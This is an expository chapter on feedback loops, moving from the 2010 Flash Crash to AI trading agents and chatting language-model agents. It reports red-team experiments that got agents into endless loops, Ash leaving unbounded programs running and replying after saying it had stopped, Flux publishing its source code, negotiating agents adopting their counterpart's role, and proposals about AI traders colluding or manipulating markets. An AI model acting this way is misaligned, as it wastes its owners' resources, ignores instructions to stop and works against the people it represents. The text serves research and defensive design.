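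At 2:32 a fund manager, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target sales equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had traded in the past minute, for example, the target for the next minute was 1,800.

Linking sales to volume is a reasonable way to avoid overwhelming a market, as long as the volume comes from other people's independent decisions. The repricing programs on Amazon relied on a similar assumption about their rivals' prices. On 6 May the selling took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same manager had spread a trade at least as large over five hours, using people as well as programs.

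High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they ever held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, so they were competing with the fund's program for buyers. They also kept buying and reselling, and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the same few minutes. As volume rose, the program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The E-mini's price fell by about 3 percent.

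Arbitrageurs spread the fall in E-mini futures to the stock market. When futures are cheaper than the shares they track, a trader can profit by buying the futures and selling the shares. Arbitrageurs did this on a large scale, which supported the E-mini's price but pushed share prices down.

### How resold contracts sped up the program

The 9 percent rule can be used to calculate how much reselling would produce a runaway. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands n times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. All of these trades count toward the volume, so each contract the program sells leads it to sell 0.09n more in the next minute, and 0.09n is the loop gain.

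| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Program's sales per minute once they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 989 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1,233 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | never settle |

The loop runs away only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times. It is hard to tell whether that happened on 6 May, because much of the trading had nothing to do with the fund. But a loop with a gain below 1 can still do damage. If each contract changes hands five times, the program sells about 65 percent faster than it would if the first buyers kept what they bought. Even a runaway loop would have ended once the program had sold all 75,000 contracts in the fund's order.

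### 27,000 contracts traded, 200 kept

The steepest part of the fall came just after 2:45. Other buyers had pulled back, and the high-frequency traders were selling mostly to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds.

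The high-frequency traders' gross volume was 27,000 contracts, but their net holdings rose by only 200. If pension funds had bought 27,000 contracts to keep, their net holdings would have risen by the full 27,000. A program that measures only gross volume can't distinguish the two cases, so it treats repeated trading of the same few contracts as strong demand. At nine percent of volume, this trading alone would have led the fund's program to sell 2,430 contracts, about 12 times as many as the high-frequency traders had added.

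By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, while the program still had about 40,000 to sell.

These traders buy and resell every day, so a small net change is not by itself a sign of trouble. Kirilenko and colleagues used it to identify them. They included an account only if its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 percent of its daily volume. A program that stopped whenever it found this pattern would constantly raise false alarms. On 6 May, unusually, such trading had grown to half the market while the price was falling and buy orders were running out.

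The fund's program could not have calculated the net figure, because CME publishes the price and size of each trade but not who made it. The regulators needed confidential account records to work out who was reselling to whom. The program could, however, have monitored the waiting orders, which CME shows for the ten price levels on either side of the last trade. Rising volume combined with a shrinking supply of buy orders was an available warning, though an imperfect one, because traders can cancel waiting orders before anyone accepts them. A minimum price would have been simpler and would have stopped the program without requiring it to recognize the loop.

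### Why five seconds were enough

At 2:45:28 CME's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is designed for stop orders, which instruct the exchange to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. The system pauses trading when such a chain of sales would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent.

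During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price, as at the beginning of the day. When E-mini trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the plunge.

Five seconds was a long time for programs that had been trading about 1,800 contracts a second, and without trades there were no new price falls for them to react to. Some traders still wanted to buy, but the regulators suggested that prices had moved too fast for some of them to keep up and that others had become unwilling to try. The pause let buy orders accumulate, and the auction matched them with sell orders all at once instead of at a series of falling prices.

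The fund's program kept selling after the halt, until 2:51. The five-second pause was only a twelfth of the minute over which the program measured volume, so its pace hardly changed. It had sold about 35,000 contracts from 2:32 to 2:45, while the price fell. It sold the other 40,000 more than twice as fast, in less than six minutes, while the price rose. The market could absorb these sales because buyers had returned. The program's sales alone therefore can't explain the crash.

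It is less certain that the pause brought the buyers back. The E-mini had fallen about 5 percent, and some investors may have bought because it was cheap. In a 2014 draft of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues nevertheless recommended wider use of short pauses followed by coordinated reopenings, which force traders to submit their orders together instead of racing to trade first.

Lee, Cheng and Koh are more skeptical in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*. They simulated the crash with artificial traders and concluded that changing the rules during trading can drive buyers away. They think the crash on 6 May may have been worse because safeguards in the futures and stock markets took effect at different times. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, briefly slowed trading in stocks whose prices were moving fast, and orders probably went to other exchanges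 that had even fewer buyers.

These views are compatible. Stopping E-mini trading on CME stops it everywhere, but a stock trades on many exchanges, so a pause on one may only move the selling to others.

### When everyone withdraws for safety

A separate crisis in individual stocks began at about 2:45, just as the futures market was starting to recover. As prices plunged, many trading firms' systems paused automatically, much like the circuit breakers that stop software from calling a failing service. People at each of these firms then had to decide whether to resume trading.

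The firms had good reasons for caution. The prices might have been data errors, and losses were approaching the firms' limits. Some traders feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Others worried that the exchanges would later cancel only some trades. A firm that had bought one stock and sold another to balance the risk could then be left with only one of the two positions.

Some firms offered worse prices, and others stopped bidding. A few went back to trading by hand, which limited them to a small number of stocks. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent many of those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining buyers.

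Some sell orders could then be filled only at stub quotes, which are absurd prices, such as a penny, that dealers post to meet a duty to always offer a price and don't expect anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges canceled these trades but let many others at very poor prices stand. Still, more than 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

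Withdrawing protects a firm from losses it doesn't understand, and has little effect on the market if only one firm does it. When many firms withdraw together, fewer buyers remain, so each sale moves the price further and leads more firms to withdraw. AWS's load balancers had a similar problem in 2025, when a safeguard that removed apparently faulty machines took away capacity the service needed.

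The withdrawals began with a common cause, the plunge in futures, and probably continued partly as a feedback loop. The evidence doesn't separate the two effects, because a firm could have been reacting to the plunge or to other firms' withdrawals.

Existing rules could halt the whole stock market, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. Regulators responded with a trial rule that, from June 2010, paused trading in an S&P 500 stock on all US exchanges for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the preceding five. In September, the SEC and the exchanges extended the trial to more stocks and some funds. They also adopted clearer rules for canceling trades, which gave firms one less reason to withdraw from the market.

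### The dispute over the cause

CME denied that one customer's order had set off the crash. In a statement quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the order legitimate hedging and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running.

These percentages use gross volume, the same misleading figure that the program relied on. The order looks much bigger in net terms. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions for the longer term sold about 80,000 contracts net, and investors who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 of the 80,000, which is more than two fifths of the total and more than the gap of 30,000 between the two groups. However, CME had a point that the market was already under pressure, because other investors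 sold the remaining 45,000.

The gap of 30,000 contracts was also too large for the high-frequency traders to have supported prices. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower traders who also bought to resell never held more than 1,500. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders who could hold larger positions took most of the rest.

Whether the high-frequency traders caused the crash is a separate dispute. The 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues concludes that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The version published in 2017 makes a narrower claim, based on how traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant difference in the high-frequency traders' pattern between the three days before the crash and the period on 6 May when prices were falling, but the slower traders' pattern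 did change.

This is good evidence that the fast programs did not malfunction or suddenly change how they traded. They may still have contributed to the loop, because a loop can form without any participant changing its behavior. The two booksellers' programs, for example, followed the same rules when their book cost $100 as when it cost $23 million.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders sold in a way that could make a fall worse. Over the three earlier days, these traders made about 34 percent of the sales in which a seller accepts a waiting buy order. They made 55 percent of such sales in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped to the next level, and 15 percent just afterwards. They sold to the last buyers at the higher price before slower traders could. The pattern was similar on 6 May.

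In a calm market, this speeds up price changes slightly. According to the 2014 draft, it can reinforce itself when prices are already falling, because buy orders run out sooner and the fast traders then act sooner still. The argument is plausible, but the draft does not measure how much the effect added to the crash.

Other accounts disagree about how the fund's program traded. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, it could hardly have used up the waiting buy orders. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available, and this finding favors the regulators on that point.

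Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some in the industry doubted the regulators' explanation, and suggested that the hot potato trading might be a distraction from the real cause. Lee and colleagues found no direct link between the crash and high-frequency trading itself. They blamed the dominance of strategies that respond to the same market data in similar ways, along with uneven safeguards. In their earlier simulations, the market broke down once 60 to 80 percent of traders followed automatic strategies, because nearly all of them wanted to be on the same side during extreme moves.

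Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which fits the evidence best. Bad news was a common cause that made many investors sell and many buyers hesitate. The fund's program and the high-frequency traders then reacted to each other through volume, and falling prices led to more selling and more withdrawals from the market. Removing any one of these might have made the crash much smaller, so no single one can be called the cause.

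### Warnings about AI traders

In 2026 the Bank of England repeatedly warned that AI agents could worsen market shocks. Its warnings describe both mechanisms, common causes and feedback loops.

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, mainly described AI agents reacting to a common cause. If they respond similarly to the same triggers, she said, they could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She suggested studying whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

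*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026) presents a model that also begins with a common cause. It concerns apps in which an AI agent reads the news, proposes investments, checks the risk and makes the trades. Each client gets what looks like personal advice, but millions of clients may be relying on the same underlying AI model. If that AI model rates a piece of news as negative, all of their agents may sell at once.

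The agents also follow automatic risk rules, which make them sell when prices become volatile or a portfolio has lost a certain amount. This creates a feedback loop, because the first sales push prices down and make them more volatile, which triggers the rules in other portfolios. Something similar happened in the stock market crash of October 1987, when investors had $60 billion to $90 billion under "portfolio insurance", which used a formula to sell shares as prices fell.

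Decorrelating the advice, as proposed in the title, means making the agents' recommendations less alike. That should weaken the common cause, but it would do less about the loop, because agents with different opinions can still sell together if their risk rules all react to the same volatility. A single client's agent could do little about either problem. The mutual fund's program in 2010 could have done much more, because it was large enough to ease the pressure on the market by slowing down.

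In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech titled *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Collusion requires agents to react to one another, but the other two dangers could arise with or without such reactions. For instance, agents might all stop buying because of the same news, or because they notice one another leaving the market, as firms may have done in 2010.

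Hall has raised these concerns before. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported on a 2024 speech in which he warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or amplify outside shocks. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no threat to the whole system yet, but that herding might become one, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

The clearest example of agents exploiting other traders' reactions is Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou's research, presented in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). In it, well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The speculators would profit from the loop, so recognizing it would give them no reason to stop. One of the language models in the pricing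 experiments did much the same when it led a simpler program up to the highest possible price.

In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee considered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It warned that harm could arise even if every system works as intended. The committee judges that the use of such agents in critical financial functions is still limited. In an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, 80 percent of those answering in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

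## Language model agents that keep answering each other

Two chat agents that answer every message can go on for days at their owners' expense, and their messages can drift far from the original task, because nothing in a conversation forces it to end. By contrast, the advertisers at Overture stopped raising their bids when a click was no longer worth the price, and the mutual fund's program had only 75,000 contracts to sell.

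Two agents that always answer each other have a loop gain of 1, because each message from the first agent brings one reply, which brings one more message from the first. If each agent leaves one message in ten unanswered, the gain falls to 0.81, and an opening message leads to nine replies on average. If a third agent joins and also answers everything, each message gets two replies and the conversation grows exponentially, reaching 1,024 messages in the tenth round of replies.

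Even at a gain of 1, each reply can take more computation than the last, because a language model has to reread the conversation before it answers. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each message is 200 tokens long.

| Messages so far | Tokens written | Tokens reread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 990,000 |
| 300 | 60,000 | about 9 million |
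| 1,000 | 200,000 | about 100 million |

If an agent rereads the whole conversation before each reply, ten times as many messages means about a hundred times as much rereading. Many agents limit this by compressing old messages into a summary. Summarizing also removes an accidental safeguard, because the full conversation would eventually exceed the amount of text the model can read at once.

### Four attempts to start a loop

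*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email, memory files and a computer's command line. Each agent had its own virtual machine and talked to people and other agents on the chat platform Discord. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, which both used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model, took part in an experiment on loops.

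The experiment grew out of a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them to write more every few messages. The agents' messages alone would have looked much the same in a real loop, so the owner needed to check who else was writing. The researchers then tried four times to create a loop on purpose, each time with instructions from someone who was not the agents' owner.

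In the first attempt, a researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and reported that the files were stable. Ash's stopping rule was sensible, and no loop formed.

The researcher next asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and to monitor that file, so that every check would change what Ash was checking. Ash handed the work to two small background programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and declared the setup complete. Neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, programs interfering with each other, and trouble shutting them down later. It left both programs running and offered to build a version that could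 handle more files.

For the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages, which carried its user ID, for messages from a second Flux. It concluded that it was the same agent running in two places and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the other copy's. Ash correctly wrote that Flux was interpreting its own messages as replies from "the other Flux", but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion itself and ended the conversation.

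Flux was reacting to its own output. Its supposed twin could write only when Flux did, so it didn't answer Flux's last message, as a real twin would have.

The researcher produced the loop on the fourth attempt by asking Ash and Flux how agents coordinate and telling them to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time, the two agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a skill, a reusable set of instructions that an agent can load when needed. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

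This loop ran slowly, using fewer than 7,000 tokens a day (roughly ten pages of text), so a monitor that looks for sudden bursts of activity could easily have missed it. Marking the messages as automatic would not have helped either, because the researcher had told each agent to answer the other.

The experiment is good evidence that agents will follow an instruction that has no end, but much weaker evidence that they fall into endless conversation on their own. In the third attempt, where nobody had told them to keep replying, they stopped within minutes. Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents rarely took the initiative, even when instructed to act autonomously, and usually asked people for directions. Technical faults may partly explain this, since scheduled tasks often failed to run. Some details may change, because the project's website, Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos*, collects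 corrections proposed by readers of the chat and session logs.

These loops are a security problem even if agents seldom start them on their own. A single request from someone with no authority over Ash or Flux started a loop that used their owner's computing resources. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an agent reads) caused endless loops of actions in more than 80 percent of attempts.

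Ash twice described a problem correctly and did nothing about it. Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out well-defined subtasks alone but could not reliably recognize when to hand control back to their owner. Ash's two diagnoses suggest that an agent can also identify a loop without seeing a need to end it.

### Announcing the end without stopping

In another of the case studies, Ash did try to end a conversation. It had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them confronted it on Discord, rejected each concession as insufficient, and finally told it to leave the server. Ash agreed and then announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it kept responding whenever someone new addressed it. Its owner intervened after more than an hour.

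Shapira and colleagues explain that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. It could only write that it had stopped, when it needed to stop writing. They argue that even an agent with perfect judgment would have failed without a mute function.

Most of the other participants here were people, who could have chosen not to reply. An agent that answers every message would also have answered the announcement, so a polite goodbye can keep a loop going. To end the loop, an agent needs the option of not replying.

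OpenClaw already offers this in one situation. Every 30 minutes by default, it prompts the agent to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent gives a fixed reply that the software discards, so nobody can react to it. Ash needed something similar for chat messages.

### A night of "eternal transcendence"

Two agents in a real business also had trouble ending their conversations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of its Claude model named Claudius. In the project's second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and curb its habit of giving discounts. The two agents discussed strategy in their own channel on Slack, a workplace chat service.

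Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been chatting all night and had spiraled into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash announced an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT" after 12 hours and 47 minutes of work. Claudius promised to give "the ultimate final response and conclusion", repeated Cash's phrases in capitals, and listed the night's results, including revenue of "$527+infinite pipeline" and 27 notes about the journey.

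In nearly every line, an agent declared the work finished, which gave the other agent something to confirm. The messages still had the form of progress reports, but most of the business content was gone. A program that searched for words such as "final" or "complete" would have found many of them, even though the conversation was not ending.

Cash was supposed to provide discipline, but it ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic concluded that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped the nighttime talk. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, which made merchandise, and attributes this partly to the clear separation between that agent's work and Claudius's.

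### Conversations that end in the same place

In 2025, Anthropic reported that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 kept reaching what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with hardly any words in more than 90 percent of the conversations.

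One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the message it received. The loop gain for enthusiasm is then above 1, even though the number of messages per round stays constant. The tone escalates until the messages can hardly become more enthusiastic, then stays near that limit. This would fit the messages between Claudius and Cash, but nobody has established that it is the cause.

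Other companies' models can end up in the same state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of seven models talk to each other. Each conversation began with "Hello!", had no task, and lasted 60 messages. The copies of Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual or symbolic stage before the halfway point and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not follow this pattern.

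The study had only five conversations per model, and one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also judged which stage each conversation had reached. An open-ended prompt with no task probably makes drift more likely. But Claudius and Cash drifted even though they had a shop to run, so having a task doesn't fully prevent it.

The state seems more wasteful than dangerous. After these conversations, models with room to improve responded safely to more of the harmful requests in a standard test. Lopez-Sola and colleagues do not attribute this to the spiritual content, partly because a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek's model.

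Ko and Geiping's own study used debates instead of free conversation. In each debate, two agents spent 20 turns arguing for and against a statement on one of 20 controversial topics. The researchers converted each response into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for the topic to reduce the influence of subject matter, so the remaining values mostly reflected how a model wrote.

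When models debated copies of themselves, different models' conversations started out close together and then moved apart. Each model's debates ended in their own region, whatever the topic. The regions were broad, but the distance from each model's endings to the nearest other model's was at least 1.5 times the spread of its own. The same pattern appeared when neither agent had a side to defend. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

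When two different models debated, they finished on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated itself, but some models moved more than others. Ko and Geiping found that Claude Haiku moved on average only 27 percent of the way from its usual endpoint toward its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Other models, such as GPT-4o mini, led their partners to flatter more.

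A conversation between two different models can therefore still drift, because one model may lead the other to where its own conversations usually end. The effect also varies by pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68 percent closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart.

Repeated exchanges don't always amplify opinions. When models talked to themselves without an assigned side, their opinions settled at a steady level instead of growing more and more extreme. In debates between different models, some opinions softened, some reversed and others stayed fixed. An agent that looked only for increasingly extreme opinions would miss conversations that have settled into a model's usual manner and stopped making progress.

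### Taking on the other side's role

Drift matters more when an agent is negotiating for somebody. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in which an agent abandons its role and starts to talk or decide like its counterpart. In one example, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer began to write like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted the package without correcting the other agent, though a person on either side would probably have noticed the switch at once.

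The Salesforce researchers tested 66 combinations of models and instructions in more than 2,500 conversations. Most involved a customer and a seller negotiating over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. The researchers used another language model to check each completed conversation for whether an agent had taken on the other's role. Its results matched those of human reviewers in 91 percent of a sample of 150 conversations.

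Echoing rates varied with the model and the kind of deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations in every kind of deal, while GPT-5 echoed in 2 to 10 percent. GPT-4o ranged from 17 percent when buying supplies to 58 percent when buying a car. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, possibly because training gives models more practice at representing a business. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

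Models that reasoned before each reply echoed only slightly less often than those that did not (about 33 percent of conversations, compared with 38 percent), and the level of reasoning effort, whether low, medium or high, made almost no difference. Explicitly telling a customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue reduced echoing in some models but did not eliminate it.

Echoing began after 7.6 turns on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that an agent's instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. That is plausible, but most of the conversations ended in fewer than ten turns, which limited how late echoing could begin, so the average is a poor guide to longer conversations. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed least often, and when they did, they started around the third or fourth turn.

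The most effective remedy was a fixed format. Each agent had to fill in two fields, its role and its message, and only the message went to the other agent. The agent thus restated its role with every reply, and echoing fell to 9 percent. The researchers tested the format only on OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Sonnet. For technical reasons they left out the Gemini 2.5 models, including the one that echoed most, so the 9 percent can't be compared with that model's 70 percent. Restating the agents' roles every few turns disrupted the conversation.

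### Turn limits and budgets

The usual protection against endless conversations is a turn limit, which stops an agent after a set number of replies or steps. It works at any loop gain, and the agent does not need to recognize the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits in the main software frameworks for building agents. LangChain and CrewAI can cap the number of iterations, LangGraph limits the number of steps through a workflow, and OpenAI's framework raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns.

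A limit protects only the part of the program that it covers. Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per draft, and a reviewing agent can reject drafts and request new ones any number of times. The two can continue forever without the writer exceeding its limit. A similar problem can occur between separate agents. If every incoming message starts a new run, the count returns to zero each time, and only a limit on the whole conversation would stop the exchange.

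A budget limits tokens, money or time instead of turns. Unlike a turn limit, it accounts for turns becoming more expensive as a conversation grows, and it can cover several conversations at once. But a daily budget resets, so one large enough for ordinary work would never have stopped Ash and Flux, which used 7,000 tokens a day. Stopping a slow loop requires a limit on total use as well as on the rate of use.

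### The $47,000 story

The best-known argument for budgets is an unconfirmed story about four agents researching market data. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), one agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification, and this went on unnoticed for 11 days while costs reached $47,000. Anhaia writes "That number is real" in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, and traces the story to a Medium post that the site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025.

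Most retellings do not name the company. ZenML attributes the story to GetOnStack, which was building a platform to prevent such failures, and warns that the account is also a product pitch. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* found several first-person posts that seem to share one original author, but no named corporate victim and no conventional incident report. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for AI agents, still thinks the dollar figure is probably genuine.

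The weekly costs usually reported are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658 and leave $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. Another week of spending could account for the difference, but ZenML reports that the whole $47,000 was spent within four weeks and that the team stopped the loop in the fourth.

The quoted costs also grow faster than a steady exchange between two agents would explain. They rise sevenfold in one week and sevenfold again in the next. If two agents exchange messages at a steady rate and reread the whole conversation before each reply, the rereading costs about three times as much in the second week as in the first, and about five times as much in the third week as in the first. Many such conversations might have been running at once, or ordinary use might have been growing too. The accounts also disagree about what the agents were doing, since PolicyLayer describes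 one agent producing analysis and another repeatedly asking for more.

The $47,000 figure comes from an anecdote that has spread mainly by repetition, and it is no guide to what such loops usually cost. Still, none of this shows that the story is false. A loop like this could certainly happen, and a spending cap would limit the damage.

### Searching code for missing limits

Better evidence comes from the code of real projects. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues introduced IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's code for "infinite agentic loops", in which the agent can keep calling models, tools or other agents without an effective limit.

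The tool reads the code without running it. It records where the program calls a model or a tool, where it adds to its stored messages, and what determines whether it continues. It also adds steps that a framework carries out but the program's own code doesn't show, such as passing a task from one agent to another. It then maps which steps can lead to which others and looks for loops. For each loop, it checks whether the program can repeatedly do something costly and whether a limit covers the entire loop. Finally, a language model filters out doubtful cases.

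A program can have an exit in its code and still run indefinitely. For example, it may stop once the model no longer outputs a web search request, so stopping depends on what the model writes. In a sample assistant from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty answer by adding a request for "a real output" and calling the model again. The model will usually return one, but nothing in that code stops the program if it doesn't.

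Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 projects and got 74 reports. They reviewed the reports by hand and confirmed 68 (91.9 percent), across 47 projects. The most common types were retries without a limit (17) and repeated tool calls without a limit (16). Another 14 were conversations between agents without a turn limit. In the six false reports, a limit existed but was hard to find from the code.

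Fewer than 1 percent of the projects had a confirmed problem, but this is a minimum. The tool handles only Python programs built with eight frameworks, and when the researchers checked reports from two other methods, they found seven more failures that it had missed. A confirmed case means only that the code allows an endless loop, not that one has occurred. Because the filtering step varies between runs, the tool found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same projects.

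General-purpose AI tools did worse than IAL-Scan on the 264 projects where it had found possible loops. A coding agent with three minutes per project found 50 of the 68 failures and used more than 30 times as many tokens. A language model that read the files one at a time found 23. These comparisons somewhat favor IAL-Scan, because it had found all 68 failures itself and the other methods had limited time or input.

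The scanner could not have found the loop between Ash and Flux, because their instructions to keep answering came in a chat message and neither agent's code contained the loop. The same problem arises whenever two companies' agents interact, since each company's code contains only half of the loop. A scan before release can detect that an agent lacks a limit, but not which other agent will make that limit necessary.

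### Whether the conversation is useful

A turn limit counts messages, which is a poor indicator of whether they achieve anything. An agent in the vending machine simulations needs thousands of messages to get through its year, so stopping it at 300 would ruin the work. But a limit high enough for that job would let Claudius and Cash keep congratulating each other for many nights.

The echoing study shows that length can be a poor way to tell good conversations from bad ones. Negotiations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, compared with 8.7 for those without it. A limit of seven turns would have cut off much of the echoing, but it would also have stopped many sound negotiations before the two sides reached a deal. The existing limit of 12 turns per agent did not prevent echoing.

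Hou and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their tool, which leaves out cases where an agent's lack of progress can't be detected from the code alone. Whether a reply adds something depends on what it says and what the owner wanted, and neither is in the structure of the program.

Even a person reading the messages may find this hard to judge. Ash and Flux produced a working document on coordination that nobody had asked for. A reader could take it for a good result, but Shapira and colleagues count it as a warning that agents can spend resources on unintended tasks. The document might still be useful to somebody, but its value depends on whether the owner would have paid for it, which neither agent asked.

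Completing the task is not a reliable sign either. In the echoing study, every agent had a tool for ending the conversation, and 93 percent of conversations ended in a completed deal. The researchers looked for echoing only in the completed deals, so every case they found had passed the usual test of success. The hotel customer's agent booked a room within its turn limit, on terms that were good for the seller.

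## How an agent can tell that another system is reacting to it

A TCP sender can slow down after losing a packet without knowing who caused the congestion, but most agents need to find out whether another system is reacting to them, usually without access to that system's code. A shop that wrongly suspects a loop and freezes its price while its costs are rising loses money, and an agent that mistakes a customer for a bot and stops answering loses the sale.

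An agent can look for patterns in its own records, test both sides' histories for signs of influence, change its own behavior and observe the response, or check whether the other party identifies itself as automated. Each method can mislead the agent in a different way.

### Patterns in the agent's own record

Loops often leave regular traces in data that an agent already has, but each of these patterns can also have an innocent cause.

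| Pattern | How a loop produces it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rise by the same percentage every round | Two programs each apply a fixed multiplier | One program adds a scheduled markup |
| The ratio between two prices never changes | One program sets its price from the other's | Both follow the same supplier's price list |
| Replies always arrive after the same interval | A program answers each time it checks for changes | Both parties keep to the same timetable |
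| Prices or bids repeatedly rise and fall | Each side climbs, gives up and starts again | Demand varies with the time of day |
| Heavy activity changes almost nothing | Traders pass the same contracts back and forth | Buying and reselling is a dealer's normal business |
| Messages contain less and less that is new | Two agents repeat each other's phrases | The task is nearly finished |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for catching repetition. The software converts each action and its details into a short code and reports a loop if the same code appears twice within a set number of steps. An agent that checks on a delivery twice would trigger this rule, so the guide also suggests waiting for several repeats. Either version would have missed the loop between the two booksellers, because every new price was different. A program can catch that kind of loop by recording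 price ratios instead.

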